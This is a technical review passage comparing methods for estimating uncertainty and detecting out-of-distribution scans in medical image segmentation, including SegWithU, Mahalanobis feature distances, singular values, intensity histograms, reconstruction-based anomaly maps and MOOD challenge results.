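Developers can label a network's mistakes by comparing its outlines with an expert's, even though they cannot label its uncertainty directly. *SegWithU* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses these mistake labels to train a small add-on for a finished segmentation network. The original network stays frozen, so its outlines do not change.

The add-on reads features from the decoder and computes eight values at each voxel. It combines them with eight fixed patterns of plus and minus signs, and each pattern shifts the logits slightly. If the class probabilities change a lot between patterns, the prediction is unstable. The add-on uses this instability, the entropy, and the gap between the two highest probabilities to produce two maps. The first map sets a separate temperature for each voxel to improve calibration. The second ranks voxels by how likely they are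 to be wrong, and training pushes wrong voxels above correct ones.

The table gives the AUROC for finding wrongly labelled voxels, which is not the same as finding unfamiliar ones.

| Method | Heart MRI | Brain tumour MRI | Liver CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegWithU | 0.984 | 0.995 | 0.993 |
| Five networks | 0.981 | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Softmax entropy after temperature scaling | 0.971 | 0.985 | 0.986 |
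| Dropout | 0.955 | 0.967 | 0.952 |

SegWithU took 0.23 seconds per heart scan, compared with 1.72 for the five networks. Its lead in accuracy is small, and the five networks were at a disadvantage because each had trained on only part of the data. All the values are high partly because most voxels in a scan are easy background. The liver test used only ten scans.

Fu and colleagues did not test the method on a held-out hospital, scanner or protocol. Its performance depends heavily on the mistakes it was trained on. Without the loss term that ranks wrong voxels above correct ones, the AUROC on heart MRI fell from 0.984 to 0.928. Mistakes on familiar scans are often near borders, so an add-on trained on them may not flag a confident mistake in the middle of a stent.

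Mody, Chaves-de-Plaza and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Uncertainty-Error Correspondence in Deep Bayesian Medical Image Segmentation*, also train on mistakes, but they change the segmentation network itself. In their Bayesian network, some layers have a normal distribution for each weight instead of a fixed value. The network segments a scan several times, each time with weights drawn from these distributions, and the uncertainty is the predictive entropy.

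One training loss is designed to make the uncertainty map high only where a clinician needs to make a correction. It sorts voxels into four groups by whether the predicted label is correct and whether the prediction is uncertain, meaning its entropy is above a threshold. The score is the share of voxels that are either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain. If 80 of 100 voxels are correct and certain, 10 are correct but uncertain, 6 are wrong and uncertain, and 4 are wrong but certain, the score is 0.86. The loss uses a smooth version of this score, averaged over many thresholds.

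Mody and colleagues did test on shifted scans. They trained a head-and-neck network on 33 CT scans from an American clinical trial and tested it on other patients from that trial and on 50 patients in China. They trained a prostate network on 66 MRI scans and tested it on scans from the same clinic and on 50 from another collection, many taken with a coil inside the rectum. The table again shows the AUROC for detecting wrong voxels. Thin errors along borders count as correct because experts differ by similar amounts.

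| Network | Head and neck, familiar | Head and neck, shifted | Prostate, familiar | Prostate, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.730 | 0.622 | 0.925 | 0.879 |
| Bayesian network | 0.741 | 0.648 | 0.947 | 0.891 |
| Bayesian network with the new loss | 0.761 | 0.658 | 0.957 | 0.906 |
| Five ordinary networks | 0.786 | 0.647 | 0.943 | 0.916 |

The new loss improved the Bayesian network on all four test sets, but only by 0.010 to 0.020. The shift had a much larger effect. On head-and-neck scans, the improved network's AUROC fell from 0.761 to 0.658 while its Dice score fell from 0.836 to 0.763, so its uncertainty became less reliable as its mistakes became more common. The study did not test whether the shifted scans had higher uncertainty overall, so it does not show whether the method could flag an unfamiliar scan.

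### Making the uncertainty depend on the new scan

In an ordinary Bayesian neural network, the distribution of the weights is fixed after training. Networks drawn from this distribution can still disagree more about one image than another, but nothing ensures that they will disagree more about images that differ from the training data. Fischer and Özkan Elsen (2026) therefore go too far in *VIDS-Seg* when they argue that the fixed distribution prevents a Bayesian network from raising its uncertainty on such images.

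In VIDS-Seg, a second network compares a summary of the new image's features with a summary of the training images, and sets the mean and spread of the weights in the segmentation network's last layer. The rest of the segmentation network stays frozen. The spread is designed to be wider for more unusual images. The method draws 20 versions of the last layer and computes the entropy of their average prediction. During training, it simulates shifts with small random samples of the training images, some of which differ from the full set by chance.

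Fischer and Özkan Elsen tested this on a real distribution shift, though with two-dimensional ultrasound images rather than CT or MRI. They trained on images of adults' hearts and tested on 5,796 images of children's hearts. Dice scores were above 0.90 for every age group except infants, who scored about 0.84 to 0.85, so they treated the 304 infant images as out-of-distribution.

For infants, the correlation between the uncertainty map and the map of errors was 0.52 for VIDS-Seg, 0.39 for ten separate networks, and 0.11 for PHiSeg, which models expert disagreement. A perfect match would score 1. Temperature scaling raised these scores to 0.62, 0.54 and 0.33. Poorly scaled probabilities therefore explained part of the original gap, but VIDS-Seg remained ahead.

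This correlation shows that the uncertainty was in roughly the right places, not that it was higher for infants. VIDS-Seg's score for older children was almost the same, at 0.50. The paper's AUROC of 0.94 is for detecting poor heart function in infants from the segmented volumes, not for detecting unfamiliar images. The simulated shifts may also be too mild for a case like a stent, because random samples of adult hearts vary only in their mix of patients and cannot contain an object absent from the whole training set.

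## Can distance from the training data find what the output misses?

A network can label a stent "liver" with a probability of 0.99 while its inner layers produce values unlike those for any training scan. In Lambert and colleagues' lesion-only networks, the softmax scores were almost useless for detecting shifted scans, but the features just before the output still identified most of them. Several research groups therefore measure how far a new scan's features are from those of the training scans instead of using the output.

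### The Mahalanobis distance

González and colleagues built such a score for nnU-Net. It works with an already trained network and needs only one ordinary prediction per scan.

They run every training patch through the network and save the feature maps at the end of the encoder. These maps contain too many numbers to compare directly, so the software averages neighbouring values in blocks of 2 by 2 by 2 and repeats this until fewer than 10,000 remain. The result is a feature vector $z_i$ for each patch. From the $N$ training patches, they calculate the mean and the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together:

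$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (z_i-\mu)(z_i-\mu)^T$$

For a patch $z$ from a new scan, the score is the Mahalanobis distance, here in its squared form:

$$D(z) = (z-\mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

The limit of 10,000 features keeps the calculation manageable. With 1,000 patches, computing the covariance took 69 seconds for 10,000 features and almost two hours for 20,000. After that, each new distance takes a fraction of a second.

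The software assigns each patch's distance to every voxel in that patch. Where patches overlap, it averages their distances with the same centre weighting that nnU-Net uses for its labels, which produces a map the size of the scan. The mean of this map is the scan's OOD score. A chest CT patch contains about 1.8 million voxels, so the map is very coarse.

A two-dimensional example shows why ordinary (Euclidean) distance would not be enough. Suppose two features have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 in the training data, so they nearly always rise and fall together. Patch A has the values (2, 2) and patch B has (1, −1). By Euclidean distance, A is twice as far from the mean as B, at 2.83 against 1.41. The Mahalanobis distances are

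$$D(A) = \frac{2^2 + 2^2 - 2(0.9)(2)(2)}{1-0.9^2} = 4.2, \qquad D(B) = \frac{1^2 + 1^2 + 2(0.9)(1)(1)}{1-0.9^2} = 20$$

Patch A is high in both features, which is common in the training data. Patch B is high in one feature and low in the other, which almost never happens. If the features follow a normal distribution, 95% of training patches have a distance below 6, so a threshold of 6 would accept A and reject B.

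### Results on lung scans

González and colleagues trained an nnU-Net on 160 chest CT scans to outline the lung lesions of Covid-19 patients and kept 39 scans from the same source for testing. They compared the distance with six scores based on the network's output. The table includes two of these: maximum softmax probability and the disagreement between predictions on flipped copies of the scan. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the FPR95.

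| Unfamiliar scans | Distance | Maximum softmax | Flipped copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two other public lung datasets | 0.96 / 0.04 | 0.61 / 0.84 | 0.74 / 0.77 |
| Simulated artefacts | 0.83 / 0.45 | 0.55 / 0.94 | 0.63 / 0.87 |
| Scaled, rotated or shifted scans | 0.89 / 0.24 | 0.56 / 0.89 | 0.61 / 0.72 |
| Own hospital, Covid-19 | 0.93 / 0.14 | 0.86 / 0.42 | 0.89 / 0.32 |
| Own hospital, other lung conditions | 0.92 / 0.18 | 0.87 / 0.62 | 0.95 / 0.28 |
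| Spleen scans | 0.96 / 0.07 | 0.89 / 0.85 | 0.95 / 0.29 |
| Colon scans | 0.98 / 0.00 | 0.89 / 0.81 | 0.95 / 0.37 |

The distance had the lowest FPR95 in every row, and its lead was largest on the two public datasets. On those datasets, temperature scaling and the energy score did even worse than maximum softmax, with AUROCs of 0.42 and 0.31.

The FPR95 comparison is a little unfair to softmax, because González and colleagues set each threshold to accept 95% of the training scans. A network's features can fit its training scans more closely than new scans from the same source, and the threshold then rejects more than 5% of the new ones. The paper does not list this share, but it reports a detection error, which is the average of the shares of familiar scans rejected and OOD scans accepted. For the public datasets, the distance had a detection error of 0.09 and accepted 4% of OOD scans, so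 it must have rejected about 14% of the familiar test scans. By the same calculation, maximum softmax rejected only about 2%. A stricter softmax threshold would have caught more OOD scans. However, the AUROC does not depend on a threshold, and it was still much higher for the distance (0.96) than for softmax (0.61).

The spleen scans show the opposite problem. Softmax ranked them well, with an AUROC of 0.89, but its threshold let 85% of them through to a network built for lungs. This can happen when a few familiar scans have very high uncertainty scores. Suppose that 90 of 100 familiar scans score 0.1, the other ten score 0.5, and every spleen scan scores 0.3. The AUROC is 0.90, but a threshold that accepts 95 familiar scans must be at least 0.5, so it also accepts every spleen scan. A hospital has to choose a threshold, so it can't rely on a good AUROC alone.

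The distance was least reliable at detecting simulated artefacts (ghosting, spikes, blur and noise). It rose with the strength of the artefact, and most of the scans it missed had only weak ones. González and colleagues suggest that the training scans may already have contained similar patterns. Some of the weakly altered scans still had good outlines, so accepting them did no harm, but others had poor outlines.

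### Which layer should supply the features?

The result depends heavily on which layer the features come from. González and colleagues repeated the test on the two public datasets using features from other layers of the same nnU-Net. The last column is calculated from the detection error, as above.

| Source of features | AUROC | OOD scans accepted | Familiar test scans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
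| Start of the encoder | 0.81 | 13% | 99% |
| End of the encoder | 0.96 | 4% | 14% |
| Start of the decoder | 0.96 | 6% | 12% |
| End of the decoder | 0.50 | 0% | 100% |

With features from the end of the decoder, the detector rejected every unfamiliar scan, but it also rejected every familiar one.

The same thing happened with a second architecture, HighResNet, which has no separate encoder and decoder. With features from one of its early blocks, the detector had an AUROC of 0.94 and accepted no OOD scans. Its detection error of 0.47 implies that it also rejected about 94% of the familiar test scans, or roughly 37 of 39. With features from a later block, the AUROC was lower, at 0.84, but the detector rejected fewer of the familiar scans, about 74%. González and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold was too low for this network. The AUROC of 0.94 suggests that a better threshold existed,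 but finding it would require familiar scans that the network had not trained on.

Other studies have used different layers successfully. Lambert and colleagues took features from the penultimate layer, close to where González and colleagues had no success. The best layer for one network may therefore not suit another.

### Singular values

In *Improving Calibration and Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation*, Karimi and Gholipour reduce a whole scan to 14 numbers. They arrange the 14 channels of a 3D U-Net's last feature maps as a matrix $F$, with one row per voxel and one column per channel. A singular value decomposition, $F = USV$, splits $F$ into independent patterns. The 14 singular values, on the diagonal of $S$, measure the strength of each pattern.

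For example, if two channels both have the values (1, 1, 0, 0) across four voxels, they duplicate each other, and the singular values are 2 and 0. If the second channel is (0, 0, 1, 1) instead, the channels respond to different voxels, and both singular values are 1.41. Each channel is active on two voxels in both cases, so the singular values differ only because of how the channels overlap.

Karimi and Gholipour take the logarithm of the singular values and rescale the resulting vector to unit length, so that a scan does not count as different just because it is brighter overall. The OOD score is the Euclidean distance between this vector and that of the most similar training scan. To set a threshold, they compare each training scan with all the others, then add 2.5 standard deviations to the mean of these distances.

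They tested the method in three settings. In the first, a network trained on eight datasets that included fetal brains, prostates, hearts and livers was given scans of the pancreas, spleen and hippocampus. In the second, a network trained on newborn brains was given fetal brains. In the third, a liver network was given an unfamiliar MRI sequence. The method's AUROC was 1.00 each time, compared with 0.62, 0.67 and 0.65 for the entropy of ten dropout predictions.

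In the liver experiment, a network trained on two of the three sequences segmented the third well, with a Dice score of 0.89, and the distance was below the threshold for most of these scans. With a different pair of training sequences, the Dice score on the remaining one was only about 0.40, and the distance separated those scans perfectly. This difference would have been hard to predict from the images, because all three sequences look fairly similar.

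Singular values do not change if the voxels are shuffled, so they contain no information about where anything is in the scan. They also summarise all the voxels at once, so a stent that fills a tiny part of an abdominal scan may barely affect them.

### More features than training scans

Woodland and colleagues applied the Mahalanobis distance to liver segmentation and found that it can fail completely when there are too many features. They first tested a Swin UNETR, which has a transformer encoder, trained on 337 MRI scans. Without pooling, inverting the covariance matrix took 2.6 hours, and the inverse took up 75.5 GB of memory. The average distance was about 1,200 for training scans, 1.47 billion for test scans with good outlines and 1.52 billion for those with poor ones. The AUROC for separating the two groups of test scans was 0.48, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

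The likely cause is that 337 scans can differ from their mean in at most 336 independent directions, while a matrix of that size implies roughly 100,000 features. The estimated variance in all the other directions is close to zero. Dividing by it turns a small, ordinary difference into a very large distance, so every new scan looks unfamiliar. This may also be why González and colleagues' detector rejected all familiar test scans when it used features from the end of the decoder.

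Principal component analysis (PCA) avoids the problem by keeping only the directions in which the training scans vary most. Woodland and colleagues kept between 2 and 256 directions. They also tried a nearest-neighbour distance, which needs no covariance matrix. It is the Euclidean distance from a new scan to its $k$-th closest training scan. The table gives the AUROC for detecting OOD scans, which they define as scans with poor outlines.

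| Score | MRI, first Swin UNETR | MRI, second Swin UNETR | MRI, nnU-Net | CT, nnU-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, all features | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Mahalanobis after pooling | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Mahalanobis after PCA | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Nearest neighbour, all features | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Nearest neighbour after pooling | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
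| Maximum softmax | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Scans with poor outlines | 14 of 27 | 7 of 352 | 349 of 352 | 22 of 248 |

PCA greatly improved the Mahalanobis distance on MRI, but these figures are less reliable than they appear. The nnU-Net results on MRI depend on only three scans with good outlines, and the results for the second Swin UNETR depend on only seven scans with poor outlines. Woodland and colleagues also report results for each method at the setting that gave the highest AUROC on the same test scans. A hospital would have to choose the number of components or neighbours in advance, so it should expect worse results.

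They argue that nearest neighbours help because segmentation features do not follow a single normal distribution. This can matter when the training scans come from several hospitals. Suppose half the training scans have a feature value near −5 and half near 5, with a mean of 0. A new scan with a value of 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, but its nearest neighbour is about 5 away. Plots of the real features showed clusters, including a separate group of 26 low-resolution scans.

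Their best settings do not fit this explanation well. For all three MRI networks, the best value of $k$ after pooling was 256, out of only 337 or 371 training scans. With $k$ this large, the score measures the distance to most of the training set instead of to the nearest cluster. In the example above, the 256th neighbour of a scan at 5 would be in the other cluster, 10 away, so the scan would look less familiar than the one at 0. The improvement on unreduced features may come from not having to invert a covariance matrix.

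Softmax was better than either distance for the first MRI network and for CT. The CT network was trained on 2,840 scans, some of which contained stents, ablation needles and surgical clips. Unfamiliar content may therefore have caused few of its mistakes, and distance from the training data can't detect mistakes on familiar kinds of scans.

Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan train a classifier on examples of familiar and unfamiliar scans instead of choosing a distance. They argue that methods such as the Mahalanobis distance often fail when a scan shows the expected body part but a different disease. Their software cuts boxes around each tumour that the network has marked, averages the features from five stages of the encoder over each box, and passes them to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Twenty familiar and 20 unfamiliar scans were enough to train it. The AUROC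 was above 0.93 for chest scans of patients with blood clots or other non-cancer conditions, four to seven percentage points higher than the next best method.

Such a classifier might recognise only the kinds of scan in its training set. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan tested this with Covid-19 and breast cancer scans, which they had not used for training, and the AUROC was still above 0.94. However, both are chest diseases, and some of the training examples also showed chest diseases, so the result is little evidence of how the classifier would handle a shift that nobody anticipated.

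### Can a brightness histogram do as well?

Vasiliuk and colleagues compared these approaches on 13 public tests. Six use a network that outlines lung nodules on CT. The other seven use a network that outlines vestibular schwannomas on MRI, which are benign tumours of the nerve for hearing and balance. The unfamiliar scans come from other scanners, patient groups or body parts, or have simulated faults.

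They also built a detector that does not use a neural network. It resamples each scan to a common voxel spacing, clips the intensities, rescales them to between 0 and 1, and counts the voxels in each intensity range. PCA shortens this histogram, and the OOD score is the distance to the nearest training histogram. An earlier version came second in the 2022 MOOD challenge.

The table gives the FPR95, on which random guessing would score 0.95. "Volume" flags a scan if the network marks an unusually large or small target.

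| Unfamiliar scans | Softmax entropy | Five networks | Volume | Singular values | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT: head | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CT: liver | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| CT: Covid-19 patients | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| CT: other scanners | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| CT: deformed tissue | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| CT: local noise, blur or contrast | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
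| **CT mean** | **0.78** | **0.68** | **0.79** | **0.42** | **0.43** |
| MRI: glioblastoma patients | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MRI: healthy people | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MRI: other scanners | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MRI: spikes | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| MRI: lower resolution | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| MRI: motion | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
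| MRI: local noise, blur or contrast | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| **MRI mean** | **0.83** | **0.81** | **0.60** | **0.21** | **0.08** |

Softmax entropy did little better than guessing in most of the tests. Singular values did much better, though not as well as in Karimi and Gholipour's own experiments. On average, the histogram matched singular values on CT and beat them on MRI.

A histogram does not record where each voxel is, so shuffling all the voxels in a brain scan would leave it unchanged. A score of 0.00 therefore means that the two sets of scans differ so much in brightness that a detector can separate them without recognising anything in the image. In the test with healthy people, for instance, the scans came from different scanners and lacked the contrast agent used in the training scans. A detector could identify them by brightness even if it could not recognise that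 they had no tumour.

This weakens the evidence from other studies that compare one public dataset with another. González and colleagues' distance had an AUROC of 1.00 on hippocampus and prostate MRI, which they attribute to differences in brightness and field of view. The hippocampus training images averaged 50 by 35 by 36 voxels and the unfamiliar ones 64 by 64 by 48, with the same voxel spacing, so image dimensions alone might have separated them too. A distance can also detect how a hospital's scans look without indicating whether the outline is right. *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues, 2026) found this for features of whole images.

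An easy test can still be relevant, because hospitals do receive scans with unusual brightness, and a histogram can catch them with little computation. But a new deep-learning detector should outperform the histogram before anyone credits it with recognising unfamiliar anatomy.

The CT test with other scanners is closer to what happens when a hospital adopts a network trained elsewhere, and every method did badly on it. The histogram accepted 88% of the unfamiliar scans. The best method, a network trained to find artificial anomalies pasted into scans, still accepted 73%. These misses matter because the Dice score fell from 0.50 on familiar scans to 0.18 on unfamiliar ones.

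### Scans with nothing to segment

Softmax entropy has an AUROC of only 0.14 on the glioblastoma patients and 0.15 on the healthy people. Much of this apparent failure comes from Vasiliuk and colleagues' scoring rule, which gives a scan the lowest possible OOD score if the network marks nothing. Neither group has a schwannoma, so marking nothing is the correct output.

For such a scan, the Dice score is 1 if the network marks nothing and 0 if it marks anything. The mean Dice score on the glioblastoma patients was 0.86, so the network left about 86% of these scans empty. The entropy detector accepted the same share, so it must have rejected nearly all of the other 14%, in which the network had marked a false tumour. The AUROC of 0.14 fits this too, because it would result if all the empty scans had lower OOD scores than the familiar scans and all the scans with false tumours had higher ones.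 If the empty scans had received the highest OOD score instead, as in Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan's detector, the AUROC would have been close to 1.

In *Redesigning Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images*, Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023) rescored the benchmark with a measure that allows for this, the average loss in Dice score on unfamiliar scans compared with familiar ones, counting rejected scans as no loss. Lower is better. Entropy came first on MRI with −0.01, just ahead of the histogram at 0.00. On the glioblastoma patients it scored −0.07, as one would expect if it accepted only the correct, empty outputs.

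On CT, however, entropy was the worst of the seven detectors by this measure too. The average loss was 0.38 without any detector. Entropy reduced it to 0.29, while the histogram and the singular values both reduced it to 0.16. The scoring rule therefore explains a large part of softmax's poor results on MRI but not on CT.

### Did averaging handicap the softmax scores?

González and colleagues averaged every score over the whole scan, which suits a distance better than a softmax probability. A new scanner changes the features of every patch, including those without lesions, so the average distance rises. The softmax average consists mostly of easy background, as in Lambert and colleagues' lesion-only test. Their comparison may therefore partly measure how much averaging weakens each score. Averaging would weaken softmax less for a large organ, which is consistent with Woodland and colleagues'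 first MRI network, where a whole-scan average of maximum softmax reached 0.96 for livers.

The natural alternative is to average over the predicted target, but this has not made the output-based scores work well. Karimi and Gholipour's entropy baseline averaged this way and still reached only 0.62 to 0.67. Vasiliuk and colleagues found that averaging over the target improved softmax entropy but worsened the scores from dropout and from five networks, so they used whichever averaging rule worked better for each score. The output-based scores still did far worse than the histogram on CT.

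More elaborate ways of scoring the output might do better. Zenk and colleagues treat a single network with mean entropy as the naive baseline. In their tests, the best score came from comparing the complete outlines produced by several networks, and the Mahalanobis distance was not among the best methods. They were looking for bad outlines rather than unfamiliar scans, so their ranking does not overturn González and colleagues' results. But it suggests that mean softmax is a weak baseline, and that beating it is not enough to show that distances are better than every score computed from the output.

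## Can out-of-distribution voxels be located within a scan?

A warning for a whole scan doesn't show a clinician where the unfamiliar part, such as a stent, is. Locating that part is harder than flagging the scan, because a scan-level score can combine slight changes from millions of voxels, while a map has to be right at each voxel.

### Why the usual scores make poor maps

Softmax entropy is high along organ borders in every scan. In a scan with voxels 1 mm wide, a border band two voxels thick around a 1.5-litre liver would contain at least 127,000 voxels or so, the figure for a sphere, which has the smallest surface for its volume. A stent 10 mm wide and 60 mm long fills about 4,700. If all of these voxels had equally high entropy, the stent would make up less than 4% of the flagged voxels. Mutual information reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since Kahl and colleagues found that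 mutual information was also fairly high at the borders of real lung nodules.

Entropy maps can also miss an unfamiliar lesion completely. If the network labels the lesion as background with a probability of 0.999, its entropy is 0.008, as low as in healthy tissue. Averaging entropy over the predicted structures doesn't help because the average excludes voxels labeled as background, which is also why it couldn't flag the organs that the IMPACT-Seg networks missed.

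Feature distances don't depend on the predicted label, but González and colleagues' distance map is so coarse that a stent would also raise the distance for a large block of ordinary tissue around it.

### Comparing a scan with its reconstruction

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. If it has trained only on normal scans, it should fail to rebuild a stent and produce ordinary tissue in its place. The anomaly score at voxel $i$ is the residual, the difference between the original brightness $x_i$ and the rebuilt brightness $\hat{x}_i$:

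$$r_i = |x_i - \hat{x}_i|$$

This score doesn't use the segmentation, so it can be high on a lesion that the segmentation network confidently missed. But "normal" means whatever was in the autoencoder's training data. To find tissue unlike what a particular segmentation network was trained on, the autoencoder should be trained on the same scans as that network.

A plain autoencoder may still reproduce part of the anomaly. *Anomaly detection through latent space restoration using vector-quantized variational autoencoders* (2020) therefore adds a second model. The first network turns the image into a grid of codes from a fixed set, and the second learns which codes usually occur together. For a new scan, the software replaces improbable codes with more likely ones, rebuilds the image and compares it with the original. The results come from only four people per dataset, with artificial anomalies.

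The second model can also be a transformer or a diffusion model, which Pinaya, Graham and colleagues used on brain scans. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from normal images. To find an anomaly, the software adds noise to the scan and the model removes it, which should replace unfamiliar details with ordinary ones. Too little noise leaves the stent in the image, while too much also changes the patient's normal anatomy, so the residual is high in healthy tissue. Latent diffusion models work on a compressed version of the scan, which saves memory.

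All these methods compare brightness, and *Achieving state-of-the-art performance in the Medical Out-of-Distribution (MOOD) challenge* points out that they are worse at locating anomalies about as bright as healthy tissue. Suppose healthy liver has a brightness of 0.50, a tumour 0.53 and the surrounding fat 0.35. Even a perfect restoration leaves a residual of only 0.03 at the tumour. If the reconstruction also moves the edge of the liver by one voxel, the residual at the edge is 0.15. Ordinary borders can therefore hide the anomaly in a residual map too, although a metal stent on CT would be bright enough to stand out.

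### Training on pasted anomalies

Another approach is to create anomalies with known locations and train a network to segment them. *Detecting Outliers with Foreign Patch Interpolation* (2020) introduced a simple way to do this, known as FPI. The software takes a patch from one normal scan and blends it into another:

$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,x_{\text{foreign}}$$

If a voxel has a brightness of 0.4 in the first scan and 0.8 in the foreign patch, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 gives a brightness of 0.6. The network learns to predict $\alpha$ at each voxel, which is zero outside the patch. Because the patch's texture comes from a real scan, the network can't just rely on unnatural texture.

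It can, however, detect the sharp edges of the patch. *Achieving state-of-the-art performance* tested this on abdominal CT using average precision (AP), the share of flagged voxels that are truly anomalous, averaged as the threshold falls and the detector finds more of the anomaly. A network trained on sharp-edged boxes had an AP of 0.845 on test scans whose anomalies had unsmoothed edges. Adding 60 scans with smoothed anomalies to the test set lowered the AP to 0.740, which suggests the network had partly learned to detect edges.

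Training on smoothed edges as well lowered the AP further, to 0.681, because the network became worse at finding sharp-edged anomalies, although it improved on the harder ones. More varied shapes helped, and combining a network trained on sharp edges with one trained on both kinds of edge raised the AP to 0.881. Larger pasted anomalies and more overlap between patches brought it to 0.940. All the test anomalies were artificial, so these gains don't show how well the network would find a real tumour or stent.

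### Results of the MOOD challenge

The MOOD challenge is the most direct comparison of these methods. *MOOD 2020* (Zimmerer, Full and colleagues, 2022) describes its first edition. Participants received 800 brain MRI scans of healthy people aged 22 to 35, all taken with the same scanner model and protocol, and 550 abdominal CT scans of people aged 50 or older from 15 centres. The organisers had selected scans with no apparent anomalies beyond common variations.

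Each entry gave every scan an anomaly score in the scan-level task and every voxel one in the voxel-level task. The organisers kept the test scans secret and ran the entries themselves, so nobody could tune a method to the test anomalies. The anomalies included tumours, local changes in contrast, and photographs inserted into the scan, such as one of a gorilla. The scan-level task also included changes to the whole image, such as heavy blurring or missing slices.

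Eight teams submitted valid entries. The table gives the AP for the six that described their methods.

| Method | Scan, brain | Scan, abdomen | Voxel, brain | Voxel, abdomen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted patches (FPI) | 0.962 | 0.874 | 0.449 | 0.394 |
| Autoencoder plus a network trained on artificial anomalies | 0.845 | 0.871 | 0.416 | 0.288 |
| Replacing improbable codes | 0.873 | 0.874 | 0.273 | 0.217 |
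| Autoencoder comparing image features | 0.840 | 0.861 | 0.211 | 0.221 |
| U-Net reconstruction | 0.792 | 0.876 | 0.201 | 0.239 |
| Linear reconstruction | 0.800 | 0.770 | 0.204 | 0.014 |

FPI ranked first in both tasks. The two entries trained on artificial anomalies located anomalies in the brain much better than the others did. On abdominal scans, five of the six methods performed almost equally well at the scan-level task.

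The voxel-level scores are much lower, but AP exaggerates the difference. Random guessing gives an AP equal to the share of anomalous items, which is far smaller for voxels than for scans. For example, an abdominal scan has 134 million voxels, and an anomalous sphere with a radius of 20 voxels contains about 33,500. A detector that flags 90% of the sphere and 0.1% of the normal voxels would flag about 30,000 voxels correctly and 134,000 wrongly. Only 18% of the flagged voxels would be anomalous, even though the AUROC would be at least 0.9.

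The scan-level task provides better evidence, because it used the same measure for all anomalies. The median entry detected changes to the whole image better than local anomalies, in both brain and abdomen. Zimmerer and colleagues also inserted spheres of different sizes and brightness. Most entries did worse when the sphere was small or mid-grey, as one would expect if they partly rely on differences in brightness.

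*Achieving state-of-the-art performance* describes the 2022 winner, an ensemble of ten networks for each body region. In the voxel-level task, it came first on the abdomen but fourth on the brain, possibly because its developers had tuned the settings on abdominal scans alone. The *Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge 2024* again used brain MRI and abdominal CT, with more than 600 scans of each.

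### What artificial anomalies leave untested

Every anomaly in the 2020 voxel-level task was artificial. The organisers included a few naturally occurring conditions, but only in the scan-level task. Artificial anomalies have exact outlines, whereas experts may disagree about where a real tumour ends. The organisers could also vary the anomalies' size and contrast separately.

However, inserting an object can leave traces that a real anomaly would not. *Histogram- and Diffusion-Based Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) describes an entry that first looks for peaks in the scan's brightness histogram and uses a diffusion model only if it finds none. This works for a sphere of uniform brightness because thousands of voxels have the same value. The brightness of real tissue varies, so a tumour would rarely produce such a peak. An inserted object also leaves the rest of the scan unchanged,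 while a real tumour displaces tissue and a metal implant can cause streaks across a CT slice.

Methods trained on pasted anomalies may have a further advantage if the test anomalies resemble those used in training. Zimmerer and colleagues acknowledge this but note that these methods also did best on naturally occurring anomalies. That result is for detecting scans that contain anomalies, not for locating the anomalous voxels. It also may not hold for other shifts, since the 2022 scan-level winner had an AUROC of only 0.56 on CT when *Solving Sample-Level Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (2022) retested it on a different benchmark.

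*Detecting Outliers with Foreign Patch Interpolation* included a test on real lesions, using a collection of CT scans from 4,427 patients. It measured localisation only on slices that contained a lesion, so false alarms on normal slices did not count, although a hospital would see many more normal slices than abnormal ones.

### Letting a classifier reject every known class

Researchers can test localisation on real tissue, without inserting anything, by leaving some labelled classes out of training. *OOD-SEG* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this with two-dimensional images from surgery and dentistry. Its network has no background class and trains only on labelled pixels of known tissues. For a new image, the method gives each pixel its most probable class if that probability is above a threshold, and otherwise marks the pixel as unfamiliar.

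Leaving out the background class avoids a problem in ordinary segmentation training, which is that unlabelled pixels may be treated as background. A surgeon may leave a pixel unlabelled because it is ambiguous or because labelling everything takes too long. If the software treats such pixels as background, the network is trained to classify some liver, and any unlabelled object, as background.

Wang and colleagues divided the classes into four groups and held out one group at a time. They also divided the subjects into four groups, so that no subject appeared in both training and testing. The table gives the AUROC for three scores.

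| Score | Pig organs | Mouth and teeth | Human abdominal organs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Maximum softmax with a temperature of 10 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

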